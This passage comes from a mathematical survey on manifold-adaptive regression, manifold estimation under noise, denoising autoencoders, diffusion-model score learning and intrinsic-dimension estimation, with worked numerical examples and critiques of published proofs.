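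The lower bound becomes trivial as the label noise goes to zero, so it is consistent with the curve algorithm's much faster rate for exact labels.

### How fast the error falls in experiments

Wu and Maggioni tested MANOR on two curves and two surfaces, with label noise of 1 per cent. Each surface had two different targets. The table gives the exponents they fitted, where an entry of 0.8 means the error fell like n^(−0.8).

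| Manifold | d | D | p | Squared prediction error | Theory | Tangent error | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight segment | 1 | 18 to 30 | 1 | 0.69 to 0.94 | 0.80 | about 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Winding curve | 1 | 18 and 24 | 1 | 0.72 to 0.97 | 0.80 | about 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Bumpy sphere | 2 | 20 | 6 | 0.82 and 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.25 and 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Folded surface | 2 | 20 | 3 | 0.69 and 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.41 and 0.43 | 0.33 |

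An exponent based on D = 20 would be 4/24, or 0.17, so the prediction errors clearly follow the intrinsic dimension, though the match is not exact. On the winding curve with D = 30, the fitted exponent was above 2. That cannot be a long-run rate with noisy labels in the worst case, and it probably reflects the point at which the first phase begins to work. The theorem does not cover several of the tests, because the segment has ends, the curves have only one label, and some inputs on the bumpy sphere lie farther away than the global reach.

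On the bumpy sphere with a million examples, 28 rounds of refinement reduced the average tangent error from 0.46 to 0.009 and the prediction error, relative to the variance of the labels, from 0.071 to 0.0002. Using the true tangent spaces instead of the final estimates would have reduced the prediction error by only another 12 to 14 per cent.

The test with hitting probabilities used a sphere of radius 1 in 20 dimensions as the manifold. The four label components were the particle's chances of reaching each of four regions first, which depend only approximately on the nearest point on the sphere. The starting points were on average about 2.1 from the sphere, or about twice its reach. With 400,000 starting points, MANOR's relative squared error was 0.048 and its tangent error was 0.054. These experiments do not compare MANOR with other methods.

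### Local EGOP learning

In *Local EGOP for Continuous Index Learning*, Kokot, Hemmady and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler recursion that needs only one label and does not take d as an input. EGOP stands for expected gradient outer product, the average L of ∇F∇Fᵀ over some distribution of inputs. For a unit vector v, vᵀLv is the mean squared slope of F in the direction v.

The algorithm predicts at one point x* at a time. It first weights the examples around x* with a round Gaussian and estimates slopes by local linear regression at a random subset of them. It then averages the slopes' outer products to estimate L. The next Gaussian has covariance h·L^(−1), so it is narrow in directions in which F varies and wide in the others. h decreases from round to round. The final prediction comes from the round with the smallest error on left-out examples.

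In practice the algorithm mixes L with its value from the previous round, because otherwise the Gaussian's variance can oscillate. Suppose F has zero slope in some direction at x*, and the slope grows in proportion to the distance from x* along that direction. If the Gaussian has variance a in that direction, the mean squared slope is proportional to a, and the next variance is proportional to h/a. With h = 0.01 and a proportionality constant of one, a variance that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.05. Mixing successive values lets it settle near 0.1.

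For targets that depend only on the nearest manifold point, Kokot and colleagues state a squared error of order n^(−4/(2d+5)). The exponent does not contain D, but it is smaller than MANOR's, so the error falls more slowly. For d = 4 and a million examples, the rate gives 0.014, compared with 0.001 for MANOR. In their analysis, the Gaussian also becomes narrower in up to d normal directions. Because the manifold curves, a direction normal at x* is slightly tangential at neighbouring points, so F has some slope in that direction there. The analysis assumes that the learner receives the exact matrix L in each round.

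Kokot and colleagues predicted two angles that describe the shape of malonaldehyde, a small molecule, from 10,000 simulated configurations. Each configuration has 50 coordinates, but the configurations lie near a two-dimensional surface. On 500 test configurations, their method had a mean squared error of 0.00043, compared with 0.012 for a weighted average with round Gaussian neighbourhoods.

### The dispute over the proofs

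Wu and Maggioni argue that the fourth version of this paper does not prove its rates. They object to two theorems and to the size of the constants.

One theorem for general targets assumes that the Hessian of F at x*, the matrix of second derivatives, is invertible. It states that the Gaussian's variance shrinks like h along the gradient and like √h in all other directions. Wu and Maggioni call this scaling false under the stated assumptions, and a circle in the plane shows how it can fail. Let F be the angle around a circle of radius 1, and x* a point on the circle. At x*, the mixed second derivative in the radial and tangential directions is −1 and the other second derivatives are zero, so the Hessian is invertible. The mean squared slope in the radial direction is about equal to the tangential variance, which is of order h. The next radial variance is h divided by this mean squared slope,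 so it stays roughly constant instead of shrinking like √h.

The other theorem gives the intrinsic rate and assumes that the Hessian has rank 2d. According to Wu and Maggioni, its proof inverts a reduced Hessian that cannot have an inverse. A Hessian of rank 2d involves d tangential and d normal directions, and removing the direction of the gradient leaves d − 1 tangential and d normal directions. Second derivatives between two normal directions are zero because F is constant along straight fibres. The d columns for the normal directions therefore have non-zero entries in only d − 1 rows, so they are linearly dependent and the reduced Hessian has no inverse.

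Despite these flaws, the algorithm may still converge at least as fast as stated. On the circle, a wider Gaussian helps because it includes more examples without increasing the bias. In a separate example, Kokot and colleagues say that normal directions do not shrink when the manifold is a curve, and they give a rate of n^(−2/3), faster than the n^(−4/7) from their general formula. The correct exponent for higher d has not been proved.

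The objection about constants would still apply even if the exponents were right. Wu and Maggioni point out that Gaussian weights can produce variance factors that grow exponentially with D, and that a coefficient in the bias bound can grow even faster.

### What follows for feature learning in networks

Training sometimes makes a network respond mainly to the combinations of coordinates that affect the label, which researchers call feature learning. One line of work on it, by Radhakrishnan, Belkin and co-authors, centers on gradient outer products averaged over the whole data set. This averaging does not suit a curved manifold. For example, if the label is the angle around a full circle and the inputs are spread evenly, the average is the same in every direction of the plane, so it singles out none. The first layer of a network has the same limitation because it applies one linear map to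 all inputs. To follow a tangent space that turns, the network has to combine units that are active in different regions.

Kokot and colleagues tested whether two-layer networks do this. Their inputs filled a tube around a helix in five dimensions, and the helix spans only a three-dimensional subspace. They tuned networks with 128 to 8,192 hidden units, and also trained a ReLU network with 100,000 units and a network restricted to a three-dimensional projection of the input. The 100,000-unit network reached about the same error as the restricted one, which suggests that it had found the subspace. Local EGOP learning had a much smaller error at moderate and large sample sizes. Kokot and colleagues conclude that none of the networks fully adapted to the curve inside the subspace. The experiment covered only one family of targets and networks with a single hidden layer.

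They also trained a transformer on 50,000 points from a 25-degree arc, each scaled by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.8. The labels depended only on the angle. During training, the points that the network represented most similarly to x* came to form a long, narrow region along the radius, much like the Gaussians of Local EGOP learning. So a deep network can learn to ignore displacement that doesn't affect the labels, but the test had only two dimensions, where round neighbourhoods already contain plenty of examples. The similar shape also doesn't show that the transformer learned it through anything like gradient outer products.

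MANOR's theorem shows that, under its conditions, an algorithm can find an unknown, curved set of relevant directions in polynomial time. This is consistent with the hard curves of Kiani and colleagues, because the length of those curves is exponential in D relative to their reach, and MANOR's required sample size grows at least in proportion to that ratio. But MANOR stores a separate tangent space for every example and computes each one from least-squares fits and eigenvectors. Gradient descent on a network's weights does neither explicitly, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to reach the same result.

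## Recovering the manifold and the clean data from noisy samples

MANOR and Local EGOP learning use labels to find the manifold's directions. Without labels, a learner has only the noisy points. It may try to locate the manifold, to recover the clean version of a given noisy point, or to generate new points that resemble the data. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. A noisy point then lies about σ√D from its clean version.

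### Locating the manifold

The usual measure of error for an estimated manifold is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point on either the estimated or the true manifold to the nearest point on the other. Unlike the squared error in regression, which is an average, it depends on where the estimate is worst.

Without noise, n samples on a d-dimensional manifold lie about h = n^(−1/d) apart. Federer's bound limits the manifold's departure from its tangent planes over this distance to h²/(2τ), where τ is the reach, so tangent planes fitted to the samples can have an error of order n^(−2/d). Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2011) prove in *Manifold estimation and singular deconvolution under Hausdorff loss* that this is the minimax rate up to a logarithm if the reach has a fixed lower limit. For d = 4 and a million samples, n^(−2/d) is 0.001. If only a share p of the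 samples lie on the manifold and the rest scatter evenly through the space, the rate is the same as for np clean samples.

Error falls more slowly with sample size when noise moves every sample. *Minimax Manifold Estimation* (2010), by the same group, studies noise that is exactly perpendicular to the manifold and uniform on a fibre of fixed radius, smaller than the reach. The best possible error is then of order n^(−2/(d+2)), or 0.01 in the same example.

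Their proof compares a flat manifold with one that has a single bump of height γ. The limit on the reach forces the bump to be about √γ wide, so it covers an area of about γ^(d/2). The tubes around the two manifolds differ only in a layer of thickness γ over this area. This layer contains a fraction of about γ^((d+2)/2) of the samples. If n times this fraction is well below 1, probably no sample falls in the layer, and no method can determine whether the bump exists. Without noise, any sample on the bump would reveal it, so the relevant fraction is γ^(d/2) and the rate is n^(−2/d).

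The estimator that attains the rate for normal noise searches a long list of candidate distributions, and Genovese and colleagues call it impractical. Their simple alternative has an error bound of order only (log n/n)^(1/D). With D = 20 and constants set to one, the bound is 0.57 at a million samples.

With Gaussian noise of fixed size, the error shrinks much more slowly. Genovese and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an error below order 1/log n from n samples, and they construct a method with an error of nearly 1/√(log n). Halving 1/log n requires squaring the number of samples, for example from a million to a trillion.

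### Why Gaussian noise hides fine detail

The distribution of the noisy samples is the clean distribution blurred by the noise. Undoing this blur is called deconvolution, and it is also the obstacle in regression with errors in variables.

The proof for Gaussian noise compares a rippled sheet with its mirror image, in which crests and troughs change places. If the ripples have height γ, the reach τ limits how sharply they can bend, so their wavelength must be at least about 2π√(τγ). Noise along the sheet mixes samples from crests with samples from troughs. For Gaussian noise, this multiplies the visible height of the ripples by exp(−σ²/(2τγ)). Detecting a signal takes a number of samples proportional to the inverse square of its size, so the learner needs about exp(σ²/(τγ)) samples, apart from smaller factors. The smallest detectable ripple therefore has a height of about

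γ ≈ σ²/(τ·ln n).

By this formula, if τ = 1 and σ = 0.1, detecting ripples of height 0.001 takes about 22,000 samples, but detecting ripples of height 0.0001 takes about 10^43.

The logarithm arises because Gaussian noise both has a component along the manifold and is extremely smooth. The component along the manifold mixes crests with troughs. Noise exactly perpendicular to the manifold never does this, so even if it faded out smoothly instead of stopping at an edge, the bump calculation would still give a power of n, about n^(−2/(d+4)). The smoothness makes the damping of short waves exponential, whereas noise with a sharp edge damps them only by a power of the wavelength.

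*Structure-adaptive manifold estimation* (2019) finds that the minimax rate for exactly normal noise differs from the rate for almost normal noise, and calls this surprising.

### Fitting down to the scale σ²/τ

The ripple calculation suggests an error of order σ²/τ as a practical target, because reaching an error well below σ²/τ requires exponentially many samples, while reaching one well above it does not. Several methods are therefore designed to reach an error of this order and not to reduce it further.

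Fefferman, Ivanov and colleagues (2023), in *Fitting a manifold to data in the presence of large noise*, restate their earlier result that an algorithm can produce a manifold within about dσ²/τ of the true one, where d is the intrinsic dimension and τ is the reach. The total noise σ√D, where D is the ambient dimension, must be a small enough fraction of τ. When D is very large, a smaller number that depends on the manifold's volume can replace it in this condition. For d = 4, τ = 1 and σ = 0.01, the error is 0.0004 with constants set to one, while samples in 20 dimensions lie about 0.045 from their clean versions. The fitted manifold's reach is at least a constant times τ/d⁶, which keeps projection onto it stable for nearby points.

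Their newer algorithm allows σ to be any constant and can make the error as small as desired. It requires that for every point of the manifold, some ball of a fixed radius contains the whole manifold and touches it at that point. Every point is then the farthest one in some direction. A sphere meets this condition, but the surface of a doughnut in three dimensions does not, because its inner rim is never farthest in any direction. For an error of ε, the theorem requires about

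exp((σ/(ετ) · ln(V/τ^d))²)

samples, where V is the manifold's volume. For a circle of radius 1 with σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10^147 with constants set to one. Solving for ε gives an error proportional to 1/√(log n), like the upper bound of Genovese and colleagues. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in D only if d is below a constant times √(log log D). With that constant set to one, the photographs of the turning cup may have d = 1 but not d = 2.

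These results all depend on the manifold's reach or volume. Koulakis and Seibold (2026) point out in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* that one can often estimate such quantities only from the manifold itself.

### Averaging neighbours

A much simpler method replaces each noisy point with the average of the samples around it. Shen, Lamy and colleagues (2025) analyse two rounds of this averaging in *Local Averaging Accurately Distills Manifold Structure From Noisy Data*, with total noise σ√D comparable to the reach. They say earlier guarantees for such methods assumed far less noise, in some cases requiring σ·e^(cD/d) to be much smaller than 1.

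Neighbours are hard to choose because noise makes all distances large. In high dimension, however, independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular to each other and to the manifold's directions, so the squared distance between two noisy points is close to the squared distance between their clean versions plus 2σ²D. A ball with a squared radius slightly above 2σ²D therefore contains mostly samples whose clean versions lie near each other. Averaging m of these samples reduces the length of the noise from about σ√D to about σ√(D/m), because their noise vectors are almost perpendicular.

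Some noise remains however large m is, because samples also enter the ball when their noise happens to point towards its centre. The first average lies much closer to the manifold than the original point, so the second round can use a smaller ball, with a squared radius only slightly above σ²D. Its distance from the manifold is at most a constant times

σ·√(d·(1 + κL/log D)).

Here κ bounds the curvature, and L is the greatest distance along the manifold between any two of its points. If D = 10,000, d = 4 and σ = 0.01, a noisy point starts at a distance of about 1 from the manifold. When κL is no larger than log D, two rounds bring the point to within about 0.02 of the manifold, up to constants.

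The bound contains κL because the average of several points on an arc lies inside the arc, and this error can be larger on a long, strongly curved manifold. The theorem also requires D^(1/12) to exceed a constant times κLd. For a circle of radius 1, κL is π and d is 1, so if the constant is one, D must exceed π^12, or about 924,000. The photographs have only 150,528 coordinates. The theorem therefore explains why averaging works in very high dimension but does not cover most actual data.

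Li and Yao (2026), in *Curvature-driven manifold fitting under unbounded isotropic noise*, calculate the cost of curvature more precisely when σ is small and D is fixed. They use a weighted average whose weights have variance σ² in each coordinate, and give its value at a point z as

π(z) + (d/2)·H·σ² + terms of order σ³.

H is the mean curvature vector, the average of the manifold's bending over all tangential directions. It points towards the inside of the bend. On a circle of radius 1, a point of the circle at a distance t along the tangent lies about t²/2 inside the tangent line. The average of t² under the weights is σ², so the average point lies about σ²/2 inside the circle, or 0.005 if σ = 0.1. On a saddle, the upward and downward bends can cancel and leave only the smaller terms.

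Li and Yao state this formula for every z within a few σ of the manifold, but it cannot hold that widely. Suppose the manifold is flat, z lies at a distance σ from it, and the weights are Gaussian with variance σ². The samples are densest on the manifold and the weights are largest at z, so the average lies halfway between z and the manifold, at a distance σ/2 from each. Any weights that decrease with distance from z leave a fixed share of the displacement. A single step therefore moves a point only part of the way to the manifold, and the curvature formula describes what happens to points already on it.

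The theorem also requires on the order of σ^(−3d−5) samples, which is 10^17 for d = 4 and σ = 0.1. An earlier two-stage method by Yao and Xia has a slightly larger error, of order σ²·log(1/σ), but needs only about σ^(−(d+3)) samples, or 10^7 in this example.

### What no denoiser can remove

A noisy point can lie very close to the manifold and still be far from its clean version. Once the manifold is known, projecting the point onto it removes the normal part of the noise, because every clean point lies on the manifold. Removing the tangential part would require knowing where on the manifold the point started, which cannot be determined from the noisy point.

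For example, speckle makes a photograph of the cup differ from every clean one, but if the turntable slips, the photograph is still clean and shows the cup from another angle.

When Gaussian noise is small compared with the manifold's curvature and the scale on which its density varies, the best possible denoiser has an expected squared distance from the clean point of about dσ². For the speckled photographs in the earlier example, this is 0.0001, so the denoiser would reduce the typical distance to the clean photograph from 3.88 to 0.01.

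### Networks trained on noisy and clean pairs

An autoencoder combines an encoder network, which compresses an input to a short list of numbers, with a decoder network, which reconstructs the input from this list. For denoising, one trains both networks on pairs of noisy and clean versions of the same point, minimising the squared distance between the output and the clean version. Such pairs come from adding noise to clean data, or from matching a simulation that takes little compute with an accurate one.

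A single flat map cannot cover every manifold. Liu, Havrilla and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Nonparametric Estimation of Intrinsic Data Structures by Chart Autoencoders*, therefore use several overlapping charts. For bounded normal noise, they prove that the best-fitting chart autoencoder has an expected squared error of at most a constant times

D²·log³D·n^(−2/(d+2))·log⁴n.

If the noise also has a tangential part, the bound gains a term that is proportional to the mean squared length of that part and does not shrink with n.

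This rate is a power of n even for Gaussian noise, for which manifold estimation has only a logarithmic rate. The rate is faster here because the training data include the clean points, so no deconvolution is necessary. Each coordinate of the clean point serves as a label, which turns denoising into regression, and the function to learn is close to the projection π(x). The exponent 2/(d+2) is the one for regression with s = 1.

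Yan, Lai and Liao (2026), in *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising*, extend the result to Gaussian noise in all D directions. They write the remainder as d/D times the expected squared length of the whole noise vector, which equals dσ². If the noise is usually shorter than a fraction q of the reach, their bound consists of

- the statistical term of Liu and colleagues;
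- a tangential term, 4dσ²/(1 − q)²;
- a term for inputs so noisy that the nearest manifold point may not be unique, which is exponentially small in D.

Suppose the loop of photographs is roughly a circle. If two photographs a quarter turn apart are 37 apart, as in the earlier example, the radius is about 26. The noise has length 3.88, well below half the radius, so q = 0.5 is allowed. The tangential term is then 16 × 0.0001 = 0.0016, and the last term is negligible. The statistical term is much larger, because D² alone is about 2 × 10^10. With its constant set to one, the term is about 10^14 at a million examples, so the theorem gives the error that remains with unlimited training examples but guarantees nothing at this sample size.

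Yan and colleagues also consider several manifolds that intersect. Near an intersection, a noisy point may belong to either manifold, and the bound gains a term proportional to the share of clean data there. In one of their examples, the network returned a 1 for one noisy copy of a handwritten 1 and a 7 for another copy of the same digit with different noise.

Their tests on synthetic manifolds used ordinary autoencoders. For spheres of dimension 1, 2 and 3 in six-dimensional space, the fitted exponents were 0.67, 0.50 and 0.48, compared with 0.67, 0.50 and 0.40 in theory. But they divided the errors by log⁴n before fitting. This factor comes from an upper bound, and a real network's error need not contain it. Around n = 10,000, the division adds 4/ln n, or about 0.43, to the exponent. A fitted exponent of 0.50 there would mean the measured error fell only like n^(−0.07), so the close match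 is weak evidence for the rate.

### Diffusion models and the score

A diffusion model generates new data by learning to remove noise in many small steps. During training, one mixes each data point X₀ with Gaussian noise Z:

X_t = e^(−t)·X₀ + σ_t·Z, where σ_t² = 1 − e^(−2t).

At t = 0 this is the original point, and for large t it is almost pure noise. To generate a new point, the model starts from pure noise and runs the process backwards. For this it needs the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the density of X_t. The score points in the direction in which the noisy data become denser fastest, and it has a simple connection with denoising:

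score at y = (e^(−t)·E[X₀ | X_t = y] − y)/σ_t².

The expectation is the best guess of the original point, so learning the score is equivalent to learning to denoise. Training requires no separate clean data, because the training procedure adds noise to the data it is given. "Clean" here means the data as recorded, including any sensor noise.

If the data lie exactly on a manifold, the score grows without bound as t goes to zero. A point X_t lies about σ_t·√(D − d) from the slightly shrunken manifold, and dividing by σ_t² gives a score of length about √(D − d)/σ_t. For the photographs, this is about 39,000 at σ_t = 0.01 and ten times as large at σ_t = 0.001. These large vectors point in normal directions, so some methods can use them to estimate the intrinsic dimension. Errors in the score also grow. By the formula above, the squared error of the score is the squared denoising error multiplied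 by e^(−2t)/σ_t⁴, a factor of about 10^8 at σ_t = 0.01. Theorems therefore usually apply to a reverse process that stops at a small positive time t₀, and their bounds typically grow as t₀ shrinks.

### Rates for data exactly on a manifold

One can measure the error in learning a distribution on an unknown manifold by the Wasserstein distance between the learned distribution and the true one. If the density has smoothness s, the manifold is smooth enough and d is at least 3, the minimax rate, which is the best worst-case rate any method can achieve, is n^(−(s+1)/(2s+d)), as Tang and Yang (2025) restate in *Minimax Optimal Rates for Regression on Manifolds and Distributions*. For d = 4 and s = 1, this is 0.01 at a million samples. The samples themselves, treated as a distribution, have an error of about n^(−1/4), or 0.03.

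In 2023, Chen and co-authors bounded the error of the learned score when the data lie on a flat subspace. For fixed t₀, the bound is about n^(−2/(d+5)) if D is not too large. In 2024, Tang and Yang and, separately, Azangulov and co-authors reported rates for curved manifolds that are also governed by d.

Yakovlev and Puchkin (2025), in *Generalization error bound for denoising score matching under relaxed manifold assumption*, raise several objections to the 2024 results. The constants in Tang and Yang's bound may grow exponentially with D, which would make the bound useless once D is comparable to log n. The estimator of Azangulov and co-authors relies on the data lying exactly on the manifold. Both results also require the density on the manifold to stay above a positive constant, which excludes some mixtures of well-separated groups.

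The most serious objection is to a step that both proofs take from an earlier paper by Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki. The step relies on the claim that if the average difference between the losses of two candidate scores is small, the average squared difference is small too. This is valid if the difference is never negative, but here it can have either sign. For example, a difference that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has an average of 0 but an average square of 1. The published rates therefore lack a valid proof, though they may still be correct.

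### Letting the data leave the manifold

Yakovlev and Puchkin model each data point as

X₀ = g(U) + σ_data·ξ,

where U is uniform on a d-dimensional cube, g is an unknown function of smoothness s into the D-dimensional space, and ξ is standard Gaussian noise in all D coordinates. The image of g may cross itself or have zero reach. Because the recorded data already contain noise, the variance in the denominator of the score never falls below about σ_data² at small t, and the score no longer blows up.

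They prove that the empirical risk minimiser over a suitable class of ReLU networks has a squared score error of order n^(−2s/(4s+d)) with high probability, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on D and t₀. If σ_data = 0, they replace the flawed step with a different argument and obtain the faster rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)). For d = 4, s = 1 and a million examples, the two rates are about 0.03 and 0.01. The proof of the faster rate needs bounded data, which Gaussian noise rules out, so the slower exponent may be an artifact of the proof.

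Their bound is polynomial in D, so the error still goes to zero if D grows like a very small power of n. For d = 4 and s = 1, the bound contains the factor D^12·n^(−1/4), which goes to zero only if D grows more slowly than n^(1/48). If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound for D = 20 falls below 1 only after about 10^62 examples.

The rate can be a power of n despite Gaussian noise of fixed size because the model learns the distribution of the noisy data. If the training photographs have speckle, it learns to generate photographs with speckle. Recovering the distribution of clean photographs would still require deconvolution. Yakovlev and Puchkin also bound the total variation distance between the distributions of the generated data and the noisy data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The bound is of order n^(−s/(6s+d)). For d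 = 4 and s = 1, this is n^(−1/10), or about 0.25 at a million examples.

The best possible rate for estimating the score in this model is unknown. Gaussian noise makes the density so smooth that, for fixed D, some estimator should reach an error close to 1/n. However, the constant in that error bound probably grows exponentially with D. Yakovlev and Puchkin therefore expect that their rate can be optimal only if D is at least of order log n.

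### Work from 2026

Newer papers mostly refine the results for low-dimensional data. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) derives rates that depend on the manifold's curvature as well as its intrinsic dimension. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) replaces the manifold assumption with a more general notion of dimension based on the Wasserstein distance.

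Generating data also takes computing time, since every denoising step evaluates the network once. *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds* (2026) cites two proofs that the number of steps a standard sampler needs grows linearly with d and not with D. Both proofs concern sampling with an already learned score.

The same paper describes a method that addresses memorisation. With finitely many examples, the function that minimises the training error is the score of the training set, and following it back to t = 0 reproduces those examples. Limiting the size of the network can prevent this, but the method instead adds an inertial correction to the sampling process. For manifolds with bounded curvature, it has a guarantee in Wasserstein distance that does not depend on D.

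## Estimating the intrinsic dimension of real, noisy data

Every rate so far contains the intrinsic dimension d. For the photographs of the turning cup, we know d is 1 because only the angle changes. For most real data, we don't know d in advance, so we have to estimate it from the examples.

Most estimators use the fact that on a d-dimensional manifold, the number of examples within a small distance r of a point grows like r^d. The count also depends on the unknown density of examples around that point, so a good estimator has to separate the effect of dimension from the effect of density.

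### The ratio of two distances

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, use only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose the density is constant out to the distance r₂. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. Dividing the radius of this ball by μ divides its volume by μ^d, so the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/μ with probability μ^(−d). In that case the ratio r₂/r₁ is larger than μ, and therefore

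P(r₂/r₁ ≤ μ) = 1 − μ^(−d).

In d dimensions, a fraction 2^(−d) of the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, whatever the density. If that fraction is a quarter, then d = 2. The fraction is one in 16 in four dimensions and about one in a million in twenty. High dimensions are hard to tell apart because the median ratio of the two distances, 2^(1/d), changes little from one to the next. It is 1.19 for d = 4, but 1.035 for d = 20 and 1.034 for d = 21.

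The full method, called TwoNN, uses all the ratios. For each observed ratio μ, it computes F, the share of ratios no larger than μ, and plots −ln(1 − F) against ln μ. The formula implies that the plotted points should lie on a line through the origin with slope d. With 2,500 data points on a Swiss roll, the slope was 2.01. For a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, it was only 6.05, because a few outliers with very large ratios flattened the line. Leaving out the largest 10 per cent of the ratios raised the slope to 22.16 and hardly changed the result for the Swiss roll, so Facco and colleagues made this a standard step.

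An older estimator, which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, uses the distances T₁, …, T_k to the k nearest neighbours:

1/d ≈ the average of ln(T_k/T_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1.

For k = 2, this estimator uses the same ratio as TwoNN. A larger k reduces random error but requires constant density and little curvature over a larger region. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani later showed that one should average 1/d over the data set rather than d. For k = 2, a single point with a ratio of 1.001 gives d of about 1,000, which would distort an average of d but barely affect an average of 1/d.

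### Reading the dimension off a diffusion model

We can also estimate d from a trained diffusion model, because its scores at low noise levels point in directions normal to the manifold. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) introduced the first such method, which counts the independent directions among many scores around a data point to get D − d.

FLIPD (Kamkari et al.) estimates intrinsic dimension from how the density of the noisy data changes with the noise level σ. At a point on the manifold, this density is proportional to σ^(d−D) when σ is small. With D = 20 and d = 4, doubling σ divides the density by 2^16, and the exponent 16 is the number of normal directions. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) proved in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* that the method gives the correct dimension under realistic assumptions.

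*Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (Seo, Jeong and Kim, 2026) works out how accurate FLIPD can be. It shows that with the exact score of the noisy training set, instead of a network's approximation, FLIPD reduces to a weighted average of the training examples' squared distances from x, divided by σ². The weights come from a Gaussian of width σ centred at x. On a flat piece of manifold with even density, the weighted examples form a d-dimensional Gaussian whose mean squared distance from x is dσ², so the result is d.

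Curvature and uneven density add a bias of order σ². The squared sampling error is of order 1/(n·σ^d), and Seo and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order unless σ is very small. With constants set to one, the typical error is about 0.1 for d = 4, σ = 0.1 and a million examples. For d = 12 with the same σ and number of examples, a neighbourhood of the same size contains one millionth of an example on average, so the error bound is too large to be useful.

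*A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) estimates intrinsic dimension from the error in predicting the added noise, which every diffusion model already computes in training. For data exactly on a d-dimensional manifold, the best possible denoiser leaves a squared error of about dσ², where σ² is the noise variance in each coordinate, so dividing the error by σ² gives about d.

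### How noise raises the estimate

Yeats and colleagues also derive what happens when the data themselves have a thickness w, meaning Gaussian noise of standard deviation w in each normal direction. The ideal network's error becomes

d + (D − d)·w²/(σ² + w²).

With D = 20 and d = 4, this is 4.2 when σ is ten times w, 12 when σ equals w, and 19.8 when σ is a tenth of w. The added noise sets the scale of the measurement, and at scales well below the thickness of the data, the estimate is close to D.

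A large D makes the problem worse. The speckle in the photographs of the cup has w = 0.01, and at σ = 0.1 the formula gives a dimension of about 1,500 instead of 1. To reduce the excess over the true dimension to 1, σ would have to be about 390 times w.

Noise can also inflate estimates based on distances between neighbours. Facco and colleagues took up to 50,000 points on a plane and added small Gaussian noise in 20 further directions. With about 1,000 points, neighbours were far enough apart for the noise not to matter, and the estimate was 2. With more points, the neighbours were closer together and the estimate rose.

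An estimate can therefore rise before the noise affects learning. In the earlier tube of radius 0.1 with D = 20 and d = 4, noise slows regression for s = 1 only after about a million examples. By then the nearest neighbour is only about 0.08 away, less than the tube's radius, so TwoNN would give a dimension well above 4, even though the learner has improved at the rate for d = 4 up to that point. Predicting the learner's error requires the dimension at the scale of its neighbourhoods, which hold about 100 examples each.

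### How small samples lower it

With too few examples, a point's nearest neighbours are too far away to show the local shape of the data. In the experiment with the noisy plane, the estimate fell towards 1 for very small samples.

In high dimensions, almost every sample is too small to estimate the dimension accurately. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) estimated the dimension of evenly filled cubes from 32,000 points. The estimate was 1.97 for the two-dimensional square but only 34 for the 50-dimensional cube. If we ignore the faces of the 50-dimensional cube, the volume formula puts the nearest neighbour about 1.5 side lengths away. Every neighbourhood therefore extends past the faces, so the number of neighbours within distance r grows more slowly than r^50, which lowers the estimate.

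Yeats and colleagues compared several estimators on 2,000 points from manifolds of known dimension. The table gives the average error in the estimated dimension. The two diffusion methods use a transformer and σ = 0.05, and the other three use 50 neighbours. Simplex skewness estimates dimension from the angles between neighbours.

| Manifold | d | D | Denoising error | FLIPD | Levina–Bickel | TwoNN | Simplex skewness |
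|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 16 | 64 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Ball | 16 | 64 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Twin peaks | 128 | 256 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 79 | 83 | 7.1 |
| Clifford torus | 32 | 128 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 30 |
| Nonlinear | 32 | 128 | 2.2 | 12.9 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 1.3 |

No method is best in every test. Estimates based on the denoising error have the lowest average error, but their accuracy depends on the network. When Yeats and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simpler network, the error on the Clifford torus rose from 4 to 29.

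### Estimates at several scales

Noise raises the estimate at short distances and sparse sampling lowers it at long ones, so a single estimate is hard to interpret. Facco and colleagues therefore repeat the estimate on smaller and smaller random subsets, in which neighbours are farther apart. If the estimate stays constant over a range of subset sizes, they take that value as the dimension.

Discarding examples wastes data, so Doimo describes an alternative, Gride, that keeps them all. It uses the ratio of the distances to the 2k-th and k-th neighbours, doubling k at each step. These ratios also vary less from point to point. On a noisy spiral in three dimensions with 16,000 points, all the methods that could measure at the shortest distances gave values close to 3. At a scale where Gride had already reached 1.006, five other estimators still gave values between 1.30 and 1.48.

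Gride's confidence intervals account only for random error. For a flat two-dimensional sample with k = 256, the neighbourhoods reached the edge of the data, which biased the estimate downward to 1.930 ± 0.001. This interval excludes the true value of 2.

A plateau is easiest to find when d is small. When d is large, the estimate rises slowly with sample size even for clean data, because its bias is shrinking, so it is hard to tell whether a rise comes from noise or from this bias. Facco and colleagues saw such a slow rise for 9,512 simulated shapes of a small RNA molecule. The estimate on the full sample was 9.5 or 8.5, depending on how they measured distance between shapes.

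### Images

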